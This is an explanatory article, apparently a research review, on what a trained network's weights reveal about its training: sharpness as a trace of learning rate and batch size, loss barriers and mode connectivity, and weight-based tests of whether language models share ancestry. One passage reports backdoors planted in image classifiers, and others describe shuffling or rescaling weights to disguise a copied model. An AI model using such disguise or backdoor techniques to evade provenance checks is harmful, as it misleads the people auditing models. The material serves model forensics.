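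Early stopping can instead lead the examiner to overestimate the learning rate. Suppose a developer trains the VGG network at a learning rate of 0.001, where the sharpness limit is 2,000, and stops when sharpness has risen from 6.3 to 40. The examiner's formula gives a learning rate of 0.05, fifty times the true value.

Cross-entropy loss makes sharpness harder to interpret, even if the learning rate stays constant and training runs to the end. If a two-class classifier assigns probability p to the correct class, the second derivative of its loss with respect to its score is p(1 − p). This factor multiplies the example's main contribution to the Hessian, and it falls from 0.09 to about 0.01 as p rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Late in training, the network enlarges its scores and the factor shrinks for one example after another, which is why Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness drop near the end. With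 squared-error loss, the corresponding factor is always 1 and the drop does not occur.

An examiner might try to undo this by standardising the scores before measuring sharpness, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did. But standardising changes the loss, and the 2/η limit applies only to the loss that gradient descent was minimising.

Early stopping, overconfidence and small batches all leave sharpness below the limit, which makes 2 divided by the sharpness larger than the true learning rate. The formula is therefore more trustworthy as an upper bound than as an estimate. If a network trained by plain gradient descent has a sharpness of 40, its learning rate at the end was probably no more than about 0.05. The bound is approximate because, with cross-entropy, sharpness can be slightly above the limit. It also doesn't rule out a higher rate earlier in the run, and anyone who rescales the weights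 before release can make it misleadingly low.

### Batch size and learning rate leave similar traces

Almost everyone trains large networks on random batches rather than the full dataset, which adds noise to every gradient. This method, called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), tends to end in flatter regions when the batches are small. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues linked the poorer performance of networks trained with large batches to sharper minima. Jastrzębski and colleagues then found that larger learning rates and smaller batches both lower the sharpness that SGD reaches.

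Cohen and colleagues trained their two-layer network with different batch sizes. With large batches, sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed just above it, as in full-batch training. Smaller batches gave lower sharpness. With batches of 8 and cross-entropy loss, sharpness fell through most of training. The fall began when the network classified only 66% of its training images correctly, which is too early for overconfidence to explain it. In general, sharpness under SGD need not settle at any fixed value, and no formula predicts its level from the learning rate and batch size.

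They did find a more regular pattern. They trained the network with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 32, paused at intervals, and estimated how the full training loss would change, on average, after one more step. With those settings, the average change was sometimes a rise and sometimes a fall. It was consistently a rise if they doubled the learning rate or halved the batch size for that step, and consistently a fall if they halved the learning rate or doubled the batch size. Training had brought the weights to a point where the learning rate and batch size in use were at the threshold between lowering the loss and raising it.

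A second-order approximation shows what an examiner could learn from such a test. Let g be the full gradient, Σ the covariance of the gradients from single examples, and B the batch size. The expected change in loss from one step is about

−η‖g‖² + ½η² [gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B]

The first term is the progress the step would make if the loss were a straight slope, and the second is the cost of curvature. The part containing Σ is the cost of noise, which halves when the batch size doubles. The border lies where the two terms cancel:

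η = 2‖g‖² / [gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B]

The examiner can estimate everything on the right except B from the weights and the training data. The result is not one learning rate but a curve of possible pairs, with a larger learning rate for every larger batch. If the batches are so small that noise dominates, the equation reduces to

η/B = 2‖g‖² / tr(HΣ)

In that case only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters. A learning rate of 0.01 with batches of 32 fits the measurement exactly as well as 0.02 with batches of 64, and a more precise measurement would not separate them. An examiner who learned either value from another source could work out the other. Cohen and colleagues tested this border on a single network, without momentum and at a constant learning rate, so it is a promising idea for an examiner but not an established method.

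More recent work on SGD has the same gap. Lee and Lee describe a measure called batch sharpness, which Andreyev and Beneventano introduced in 2024. It is the curvature along the gradient of a random batch, averaged over many batches, instead of the largest curvature in any direction. The limit on this quantity is again 2/η. But an examiner who doesn't know the developer's batch size has to guess it, and each guess gives a different estimate of the learning rate. With momentum, the limit also depends on the batch size.

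Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the amount of noise in SGD depends as much on momentum as on the learning rate. In networks with normalisation layers, it also depends as much on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Low sharpness may therefore be good evidence of noisy training without showing which setting caused the noise.

### Sharpness follows the learning rate better than it follows performance

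It is easier for an examiner to tell only which of two networks had the larger learning rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, although they were testing whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in modern networks, because Jiang and colleagues' encouraging results came from small convolutional ones.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher error minus the share in which it has the lower error. A correlation of 0.30 means that the sharper model has the higher error in 65% of pairs. The table gives the range of correlations they obtained with different definitions of sharpness and different radii.

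| Models | Number | What differed in training | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Weight decay, image augmentation, dropout and stochastic depth, learning rate of a final stage | −0.55 to 0.46 |
| CLIP, an image and text model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | Learning rate, length of training, weight decay, label smoothing, augmentation | −0.21 to 0.20 |
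| BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another | 50 | Random seed only | −0.37 to 0.05 |
| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | Learning rate, augmentation, mixing of images, sharpness-aware minimisation | −0.53 to 0.30 |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | The same | −0.68 to −0.04 |

The last two rows include only networks that misclassified at most 1% of their training images. No definition of sharpness reliably predicted performance. For the vision transformers on CIFAR-10, every correlation was negative, so sharper networks tended to do better. Some pairs of these networks had the same test error even though one was ten times as sharp as the other.

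In both groups of CIFAR-10 networks, those trained with larger learning rates had lower adaptive sharpness. The pattern was clearest among networks with the same augmentation and the same choice about mixing, which blends pairs of training images. The fine-tuned CLIP models also had lower sharpness at larger learning rates.

In the CLIP models, sharpness tracks the learning rate but can mislead about performance. CLIP learned from a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and its original features cope well with unusual images. Fine-tuning at a large learning rate produces a flatter model, but it also changes those features more, so the model makes more mistakes on drawings and other unfamiliar kinds of picture. For one collection of difficult photographs, the correlation between sharpness and error was as low as −0.67. ResNets trained from scratch at a large learning rate are also flatter, but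 they can perform better.

These results are encouraging for an examiner because the CIFAR-10 networks were trained with a realistic recipe. Andriushchenko and colleagues used SGD with momentum, raised the learning rate over the first 40% of training and then lowered it steadily. By the end, 2/η no longer predicted sharpness well, so an examiner could not use it to calculate the learning rates. But the networks trained at larger rates were still flatter, so their sharpness still reflected the order of the learning rates.

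However, the order was less clear across different kinds of augmentation, and an examiner may not know which kind a developer used. Andriushchenko and colleagues also did not try to infer the learning rates of new networks. Their evidence comes from closely matched models, so it supports comparisons between such models much more strongly than judgments about a single model of unknown origin.

### Training that aims for flatness

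Some developers reduce sharpness on purpose. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, begins each step by moving the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there, returns to the original weights, and uses that gradient to update them.

The one-weight example shows why this discourages steep valleys. Ordinary gradient descent settles at the minimum whenever the curvature is below 2/η. SAM always calculates its gradient a distance ρ further up the slope, so it overshoots and ends up jumping between two points, each at a distance from the minimum of

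ηaρ / (2 − ηa)

With η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.05, this distance is 0.05 when the curvature is 20, and the loss there is 0.025. When the curvature is 36, the distance is 0.45 and the loss is about 3.6. Both curvatures are below the stability limit of 2/η = 40, so plain gradient descent could reach zero loss in either valley, but SAM can reach a low loss only in the flatter one. A network trained with SAM may therefore finish with sharpness well below 2/η, and an examiner who does not know SAM was used would overestimate the learning rate.

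In weight averaging, the developer saves the weights at several points late in an SGD run and releases their average. Izmailov and colleagues proposed this in 2018, partly to reach flatter solutions. If the saved weights lie on opposite sides of a valley, their average lies nearer the bottom and has a lower loss. But a quadratic valley has the same curvature everywhere, so averaging within it doesn't change the sharpness. Averaging can change the sharpness only to the extent that the real loss isn't quadratic.

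Averaging weights does not always reduce sharpness. In some networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using statistics from each batch, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness was higher between successive sets of weights than at the weights themselves. An average of those weights would fall in the sharper region. SGD can leave a network flat through its noise and long steps, SAM by penalising steep valleys, and averaging by placing the weights nearer the middle of a valley.

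Low sharpness alone cannot confirm a developer's claim to have used SAM, because a large learning rate or a small batch could also produce it. It is a little safer to infer the learning rate from sharpness without knowing whether SAM was used. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with three settings of SAM (none, ρ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1), then grouped them by augmentation and mixing but not by SAM setting. Sharpness still fell as the learning rate rose within each group, so SAM at these strengths did not hide the effect of the learning rate.

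## Path connectivity as evidence of shared training history

Unlike sharpness, path connectivity compares two models, so an examiner can use it to test whether they share part of their training. The simplest test is to mix the two sets of weights in different proportions and check whether the mixtures still work.

### The loss barrier on a straight line

Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of two networks with the same architecture. For any α between 0 and 1, the mixture (1 − α)w₁ + αw₂ is also a network. As α rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the first model to the second. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along the way, compared with a steady change from one end's loss to the other's:

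barrier = max over α of { L((1 − α)w₁ + αw₂) − [(1 − α)L(w₁) + αL(w₂)] }

Suppose the two models have losses of 0.10 and 0.14, and the mixture halfway between them has a loss of 0.95. If the loss changed steadily from one model to the other, it would be 0.12 at the midpoint, so the rise there is 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83. The barrier is the largest rise anywhere on the line, so the examiner has to try many values of α. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tried 30 values.

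They measured the error rate instead of the loss, and subtracted the average of the two models' error rates from the peak, wherever on the line the peak fell. The second change matters when one model is much worse than the other. If the error climbs steadily from 10% to 50% along the line, their version gives a barrier of 20 percentage points (50% minus the 30% average), while the formula above gives zero.

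Two models can have a barrier between them even if they behave identically. The two-weight network from earlier, which multiplies its input by a and then by b, computes the same function at a = b = 1 as at a = 10, b = 0.1. Halfway along the straight line between these two points, a is 5.5 and b is 0.55, so the product is 3.025 instead of 1 and the loss is about 2.05. But the loss stays at zero along the curved path between them on which ab = 1.

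### Why a curved path says little about history

Researchers don't know the shape of a real network's valley in advance, so they find a curved path by training it. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, joined two networks by two straight segments that meet at a bend, θ. They kept the ends fixed and trained only θ. Each training step picks a random point on the path, calculates the gradient of the loss there, and shifts θ to lower the loss at that point. After many steps, the whole path lies in a low-loss region.

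*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) builds the path from a chain of intermediate networks instead of a single bend. Each network is adjusted to lower its loss, but only at right angles to the path, so that it can't slide back to one of the ends. The procedure adds more networks wherever the loss still rises between two neighbours. For ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.016 at the ends and 0.032 at the highest point of the path, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. The test error rose by only half a percentage point.

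Larger networks are easier to connect because they have spare capacity. In the two-weight network, every path from a = b = 1 to a = b = −1 crosses a barrier, since a has to pass through zero, where the output is zero and the loss is 0.5. With a second pair of weights, c and d, the output for an input of 1 becomes ab + cd. As a and b shrink to zero, c and d can grow to keep the sum at 1. Then a and b can move from zero to −1 while c and d return to zero. The loss is zero throughout. Draxler and colleagues give a similar argument, in which a spare unit replaces another while that other unit changes role.

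Researchers now dispute whether the early methods worked as reliably as reported. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) point out that the training script released by Garipov and colleagues uses the same random seed unless the user changes it. Two runs with the default seed would start from the same weights, though the original paper describes different ones. When Tian and colleagues used Garipov and colleagues' method to connect two VGG-16 networks with different seeds, the training loss along the path exceeded 1.15. They also reran Draxler and colleagues' chain method four times on ResNet-20, and the highest loss ranged from about 0.5 to 1.6. Part of the gap between these losses and the original results may come from a difference in procedure, because Draxler and colleagues had replaced poor paths with detours through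 other trained networks.

Tian and colleagues' own method restores the original conclusion. It moves one group of layers at a time slightly towards the second network, rescales the weights to stop the mixing from shrinking them, and trains briefly to bring the loss back down. They repeated the experiment at least ten times for each of three image networks, with different pairs, and the training loss stayed below 0.1. They also joined networks trained with different learning rates and different weight decay. The method is slow, taking 21 hours on a high-end processor to find one ResNet-18 path.

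In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) built curved paths between two independently trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, and between two small versions of CLIP. They tested only one pair of each, and some layers ended close to the target weights without reaching them.

An examiner learns very little from finding a curved low-loss path between two models, because models with no shared history usually have one, even if their developers used different settings. Failing to find one is no more informative, since the search may have got stuck.

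### What a straight path adds

A straight line has no bend to train, so the examiner can't create low loss along it by searching. The mixtures work only if the two sets of weights are already compatible, and those of unrelated models generally aren't. Tian and colleagues compared two independently trained ResNet-18s layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for weights at right angles. The similarity was between −0.02 and 0.04 in every layer. Averaging such weights mostly degrades what each network has learned. Garipov and colleagues found that the test error of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 reached 90% in the middle of the line, which is no better than guessing.

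If Tian and colleagues are right about the seed, those two VGG-16 networks may have had the same starting weights and still had a barrier between them. That would fit what Frankle and colleagues found when they varied how much training two networks shared. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random order of examples and its own random alterations to the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the finished copies.

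When the copies shared only their random starting weights, error along the straight line between their final weights rose to the level of guessing. The one exception was a small network trained on handwritten digits, where error rose by less than a percentage point. The increase was smaller when the copies shared more training steps before splitting, and Frankle and colleagues counted them as connected once it was below 2%.

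| Network and data | Shared training needed for a straight path |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps (3%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 28 passes through the data (16%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18 passes through the data (20%) |

Copies that split later also train separately for less time, which could by itself explain the lower barriers between them. To check this, Frankle and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run after the split, regardless of k, the number of steps they had shared. The barriers were the same as in the original experiment, so the shared early training explains the result.

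A straight path with no barrier between two large networks suggests that they shared more than their starting weights. A barrier is much weaker evidence against shared training, because two networks with the same starting weights, data and hyperparameters can have one. The height of the barrier might indicate roughly when the two models' training diverged, but an examiner would first have to repeat the branching experiment with the same architecture and recipe. The examiner would also need to choose carefully which data to measure the barrier on. The ImageNet figures in the table come from test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became connected later, and Inception-v3 did not become connected within the range tested.

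The most common form of shared training today is fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model already trained on a large dataset and trains it further for a particular task. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned the same pre-trained weights in separate random runs on photographs, drawings and chest X-rays. They generally found no barrier between the resulting models. This is what we would expect from the branching experiment, since the runs shared a great deal of training before they separated.

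A barrier between two fine-tuned models does not rule out a common origin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that language models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights could end up in a small number of separate low-loss regions, with barriers between them. Which region a model reaches may reflect the strategy it has learned for the task.

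### Reordering hidden units

A straight line can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with what the networks learned. Consider a network with two hidden ReLU units that computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

which equals x for every input. The weights into the two units are 1 and −1, and the weights out of them are also 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes both lists to −1 and 1 but leaves the output the same. Halfway between the two versions all four weights are zero, so the network outputs zero whatever the input.

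The units in a hidden layer of 200 can be arranged in about 10³⁷⁵ orders. Random starting weights make every order equally likely, so two independently trained networks will almost never have corresponding units in the same places. Before mixing the networks, researchers can align them by comparing every unit in one with every unit in the other, finding the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity, and reordering one network to match.

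*Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier work on alignment, which reorders one network's units to match another's. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that networks trained with SGD mostly lie in the same low-loss region once their units are reordered, and demonstrated this for wide, shallow networks. Ainsworth and colleagues then developed a general matching method and found support for the conjecture in ResNets. But Altıntaş and colleagues report that convolutional networks remain less well connected than fully connected ones even after alignment, so alignment does not always remove the loss barrier between networks.

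An examiner should measure the barrier between two networks before aligning their units. If two large networks have no barrier with their units in the original order, chance is unlikely to explain it. If the barrier disappears only after alignment, connectivity cannot show whether the models are unrelated or one is a copy whose developer shuffled the units to disguise it.

The way units pair up when two networks are aligned can be better evidence of shared training history than the loss barrier between them. If each unit's best match is the unit in the same position in the other network, the two networks probably inherited that order from a common ancestor. With just ten units, unrelated networks would match this way about once in 3.6 million comparisons. When Juneja and colleagues aligned their fine-tuned language models, the method left the units where they were, which they took as a sign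 that the barriers were real and not a side effect of ordering. An examiner who did not know the models' origins could also take this as a sign of common ancestry, even though the straight-line test had failed.

### The same shared start can give different barriers

Altıntaş and colleagues studied how other choices affect the barrier between two networks with the same starting weights but different data orders. They began with simple networks trained on handwritten digits. The table shows the barrier, in percentage points of test error, for networks with no activation function, such as ReLU, between their layers.

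| Number of layers | SGD, learning rate 0.01 | Adam, learning rate 0.001 | Adam, learning rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 47.74 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 73.78 | 68.22 |

In four-layer networks trained with Adam, raising the learning rate fivefold turned an almost perfect connection into a large barrier, even though the pairs of networks shared the same amount of training history at both rates. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Adam at the higher rate gave a barrier of 2.86 points. Increasing the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of training cut this to 0.23, which again suggests that early training matters. Batch size, momentum and weight decay made little difference in preliminary tests.

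The barrier also depended on architecture and data. Restricting each hidden unit to one patch of the image left the networks well connected, but making all patches share the same weights, as convolutional networks do, raised the barrier. Replacing the hidden layer with attention also raised it, unless the learning rate was very low. Barriers grew relative to accuracy as Altıntaş and colleagues moved from digits to CIFAR-10 and then to datasets with more classes.

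Some models are connected by a straight low-loss path whatever their training history. A classifier with no hidden layer has a bowl-shaped loss, so the loss stays low along the line between any two good solutions, even if they had different starting weights. Such a path is therefore not evidence that two of these models share training history. An examiner needs a threshold for each architecture and kind of training, taken from pairs of models whose relationship is already known. The networks studied were small, so their figures would not carry over to a modern language model.

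### Testing whether two language models are related

The best-developed tests of common origin don't use connectivity. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models began from independent random weights. By this definition, two models can be independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned by imitating the other's outputs, so the test can reveal inherited weights but not shared data.

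One test for shared training history relies on the order of the hidden units. Common optimisers treat every hidden unit alike, so in an independently trained model any order was as likely as any other. The examiner can shuffle the first model's units 99 times, then measure how far the weights of the original and each shuffled version are from those of the second model. If the models are independent, the original has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest of the 100 versions. The examiner doesn't need to know anything about how the second model was made.

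This reasoning holds for any measure of similarity, so an examiner could use the loss barrier in the same test, but would have to run data through several mixtures for every shuffle. Zhu and colleagues chose a faster method that needs no shuffling. They pair the units in each layer by cosine similarity, calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order, and combine the results from all the layers into a single probability. One version uses only the weights, and another uses the units' responses to random text. Neither needs the training data or a loss function.

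They tried this on 21 models with the architecture of the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified them all. The probabilities for related pairs were typically below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had started from Llama 2's weights and trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text). Comparing the models' outputs worked less well. The outputs of CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, differed from Llama 2's more than those of some unrelated models did.

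Shuffling the hidden units defeats this version of the test, just as it creates a barrier on a straight line. In these models, each hidden unit multiplies two signals together. Zhu and colleagues' more robust version pairs the units of the two models once by the first signal and once by the second, then checks whether the two pairings agree. A developer who shuffles the units has to move both signals together, so the pairings still agree for related models. For unrelated models, each pairing is largely arbitrary, so the two are unlikely to agree.

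The robust test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. It also detected the relationship after Zhu and colleagues replaced individual layers of a fine-tuned model with new ones trained from scratch to imitate them. As a harder check, they trained two models on the same data with the same method but different starting weights and data orders. The lowest result from four comparisons during training was 0.027. A conventional 5% threshold would have wrongly flagged the pair as related, though results for models that were related were smaller by dozens or hundreds of orders of magnitude.

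The robust test also works where a straight path does not exist. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by removing parts of the larger Llama 3.1-8B, so the two have different numbers of weights and can't be averaged. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and identified which layers of the larger model had probably supplied those of the smaller one. Their tests cannot show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. Neither can the loss barrier, because it is the same whichever model comes first in the formula.

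## Path connectivity as evidence of what a model learned from its data

A straight low-loss path usually connects models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, but some pairs have a loss barrier between them. If the barrier arises because the two models solve the same task by different rules, an examiner can use it to infer something about what each model learned from its data.

### Different rules from the same data

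In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja and colleagues compared copies of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned on one of three tasks. They used 100 copies for MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), 100 for QQP (judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing) and 48 for CoLA (judging whether an English sentence is acceptable). Copies for the same task shared their training data and hyperparameters and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and, for MNLI and QQP, the starting weights of the final layer.

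A classifier can do well on MNLI by taking shortcuts, such as predicting that the first sentence entails the second whenever the second uses the same words. This shortcut fails on "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The diagnostic dataset HANS contains many such pairs, so a model's accuracy on them shows how far it relies on the shortcut.

Juneja and colleagues took the five MNLI models that did best on these HANS pairs and the five that did worst. They mixed the weights of two models at a time in steps of a tenth, and measured the loss of each mixture on 512 ordinary MNLI examples. Models from the same group were well connected, while a good model and a bad one tended to have a barrier between them. This barrier appeared in the MNLI loss, without any HANS examples.

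Sorting all 100 models required a measure of distance between them. The usual loss barrier compares the loss along the line between two models only with the loss at its ends, so it can miss a rise in the middle. If the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.5, even though it rises by 0.1 between the second and fourth points. The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, here 0.1. A clustering algorithm then grouped models with small gaps between them and found two clusters for each task.

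| Task | Models | Score on ordinary validation data | Score on diagnostic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 88 and 12 | 84.4% and 83.9% | 30.1% and 9.6% |
| QQP (F1 score) | 100 in all | 0.879 and 0.872 | 0.436 and 0.424 |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 47 and 1 | 0.601 and 0.600 | 0.537 and 0.576 |

Each cell lists the larger cluster first, and a perfect score is 1 or 100%, depending on the scale. The two MNLI clusters differ in accuracy by half a percentage point on ordinary examples, but the larger cluster is right three times as often on the HANS pairs. Neither does well on those pairs, where random guessing would give 50%.

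Models in the smaller MNLI cluster seem to ignore word order. Those in the larger cluster use grammar, but they rely on a different shortcut, accepting as implied any second sentence that forms a complete phrase within the first. This shortcut fails on "If the train was late, Anna missed the meeting", which does not imply "The train was late". Models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on such examples, probably because they had not learned enough grammar to recognise the phrase.

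All 100 MNLI models learned from the same data, so a model's cluster shows which rule it learned but doesn't identify its training data. Chance events in training determined the rule. An examiner who finds a barrier between two classifiers therefore can't conclude that their developers used different data.

The clusters are also unlabelled, so the examiner needs a diagnostic dataset to find out which one contains the models that ignore word order. With that dataset, the examiner could test each model directly, without measuring connectivity. Connectivity is more useful when nobody has thought of the right diagnostic, because it can show that two models differ before anyone knows how. The convexity gap also predicted HANS accuracy when computed on the training data, so the examiner doesn't need separate validation data. Comparing all 100 models took 114 hours of processor time.

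### Whether the clusters reflect rules or general quality

A model's cluster predicted its HANS accuracy much better than its sharpness did, but ordinary accuracy is a stronger rival explanation than sharpness. On QQP, the clusters' average scores differ by seven standard deviations (of the larger cluster) on ordinary validation data, compared with 2.4 on the diagnostic data. The QQP clusters may so separate better-trained models from worse ones, and Juneja and colleagues accept that their diagnostic dataset may not capture the real difference between the clusters. They also measured the gaps and the ordinary scores on the same validation examples, which could exaggerate the link between them. The MNLI evidence is better, since the clusters overlap less on HANS than on ordinary examples. CoLA adds little because its second cluster contains only one model.

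Path connectivity may not be necessary to find the clusters. The distance between two models' weights also produced strong clusters, and these predicted HANS accuracy too. An examiner can calculate that distance without any data. Perhaps barriers merely keep the two groups of models apart, and the distance is what matters.

Longer training did not merge the clusters. Juneja and colleagues followed the QQP models through fine-tuning and found that models near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one, while models near the smaller cluster's centre became more firmly part of it. The rule a model learns may therefore be partly settled before training ends.

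### Cues planted in images

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) deliberately made networks rely on different features. They added a box, three pixels on each side, to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the class. The box is easier to learn than, for example, the shape of a frog, so a network trained on these images learns to rely on it, whereas a network trained on the original images has to use the pictures themselves.

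Two tests show whether a network classifies an image by its main picture or by an added box that goes with its class. If the box moves to a random position, a network that relies on it starts making mistakes. If the box stays in place but a different picture appears behind it, the same network still gives the class that goes with the box. Lubana and colleagues ran these tests on two types of image network. They also added coloured boxes to a dataset with 100 classes, and in a third dataset they joined each photograph to a picture of a clothing item that indicated its class.

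A quadratic path (a smooth curve with one trained bend) could join a network that relied on the box to one that didn't, but a straight line could not, even after the hidden units of one network were reordered to match the other's. The curve kept accuracy high on the images used to find it, but not on images with the box in a random position.

Lubana and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training networks on images with boxes that indicated the class, then fine-tuning them on images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually kept a straight path to the original and still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared on that path and the network stopped relying on the box. In a related experiment, 60% of the training images had boxes, and training ended, as a developer's might, with 2,500 clean images at a small learning rate.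 When the picture behind the box was changed, the resulting network still predicted the class the box indicated 90.1% of the time.

These fine-tuning runs used the same clean data but different learning rates. So while a barrier between a model and its fine-tuned version may mean that the fine-tuned version learned a new rule, the cause could be the learning rate rather than the content of the new data.

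### What a missing straight path implies

From these observations, Lubana and colleagues conjectured that two networks with low loss on the same dataset are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture. Mechanistically similar networks are invariant to the same changes in the input, so if moving the box doesn't raise the loss of one, it doesn't raise the loss of the other.

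The conjecture would be false without the clause about symmetries, because shuffling a network's hidden units can create a barrier without changing the network's behaviour. So a barrier supports the conclusion only if no reordering of the units removes it. Lubana and colleagues matched the units one layer at a time, which can miss an order that removes the barrier.

They set aside other symmetries, such as rescaling, because ordinary training rarely produces two networks that differ only in that way. Ignoring other symmetries is less safe for transformers. *BUMP* (2026) credits Theus and colleagues (2025) with the first straight low-loss paths between transformers, found by considering a broader class of symmetries than reordering alone. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) also includes orthogonal changes of the weights, such as rotations, among the symmetries to allow for. If two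 transformers began from separate random weights, a barrier that remains after reordering may have nothing to do with the rules they learned. The BERT copies are a better case, because they inherited the same arrangement from their pre-trained weights.

The best evidence for the conjecture comes from forcing a barrier to appear. Lubana and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method that rewards the network for having a barrier between it and its starting point, and for representing images similarly with and without the cue. In one experiment on the 100-class dataset, the fine-tuned network chose the class indicated by the box for 21.2% of images whose picture didn't match the box, compared with 88.9% without the reward for a barrier. Without the reward for similar representations, some networks learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated, so a barrier shows that the network changed but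 doesn't identify the change.

They also offer a proof for a network with one hidden layer. Its main theorem is that two networks that rely on features of different complexity have no straight path between them under any reordering. This is the converse of the conjecture, in which a missing path implies a difference between the networks.

The claim that a barrier between two networks means they use different features is also hard to refute. Similarity depends on which changes to the input are tested, so if two networks with a barrier between them respond alike in every test, a defender of the claim can always suggest that they differ in some feature nobody tested. For example, convolutional networks that remain poorly connected after alignment may use different features, or the alignment may have failed to find the right order of units.

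The converse would say that networks with different mechanisms never have a straight low-loss path between them. Lubana and colleagues do not claim this, and a simple example shows that it is false. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and that in the training data both inputs always equal the correct answer. Weights of (1, 0) use only the first input, and weights of (0, 1) use only the second. The mixture (1 − α, α) gives

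(1 − α)y + αy = y

where y is the correct answer, so the loss is zero all along the line. But if the second input becomes unreliable, the first model is unaffected and the second one fails. Lubana and colleagues regard such exceptions as mainly theoretical and expect them when the two features are about equally complex. An examiner cannot assume this about an unknown model, so a straight path doesn't prove that two models learned the same rule.

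### Barriers that only some losses reveal

A barrier also depends on the examples used to calculate the loss. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that differ in how well they withstand evasion attacks, in which someone alters an image very slightly to make the network misclassify it. Adversarial training uses such altered images as training examples, which makes a network more robust but usually a little less accurate on ordinary images.

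In one experiment, researchers joined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to an adversarially trained one by a quadratic path, whose bend they trained to keep the ordinary loss (the loss on unaltered images) low. They then attacked nine networks spaced along the path. The ordinary loss showed no barrier, but the robustness loss (the loss on attacked images) rose to a peak between the two endpoints.

This makes sense because the search for the path used only ordinary images, so nothing kept the networks along it robust. An examiner who measures only the loss on ordinary images would see no sign that one network had been adversarially trained. To find a difference between two models, the examiner must use inputs on which that difference affects their behaviour.

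A hill in the robustness loss along the path between two models does not prove that they were trained differently. Zhao and colleagues also found a clear hill between two adversarially trained networks, and some rise between two ordinary ones. They could find a robust path by training it on attacked images. An examiner who wants to know whether a network had adversarial training would do better to attack the network itself.

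Accuracy on clean images along a path can also fail to reveal that the networks at both ends contain a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues planted the same backdoor in two networks by adding a small pattern to 10% of the training images and changing their labels. Each network then gave the attacker's chosen class for at least 98% of images with the pattern. The researchers trained a path between the two networks using 2,500 clean images. A tenth of the way along, the network classified 88% of clean images correctly, about as well as the networks at the ends, but the backdoor worked on only 1.1% of images with the pattern.

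The shape of the path also mattered in the BERT experiments. Juneja and colleagues found a peak in the ordinary loss, but not in the HANS loss, on the straight line between a good MNLI model and a bad one. On a curved path that kept the ordinary loss nearly constant, the HANS loss peaked instead. So even when a diagnostic dataset distinguishes two models, its loss may not have a barrier on every path between them.

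### Whether a low-loss region corresponds to one algorithm

Researchers often call a connected region of low loss a basin, and picture each basin as containing one way of solving the task. The online essay *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* argues against this picture using grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts getting new ones right. A common task for studying grokking is addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13.

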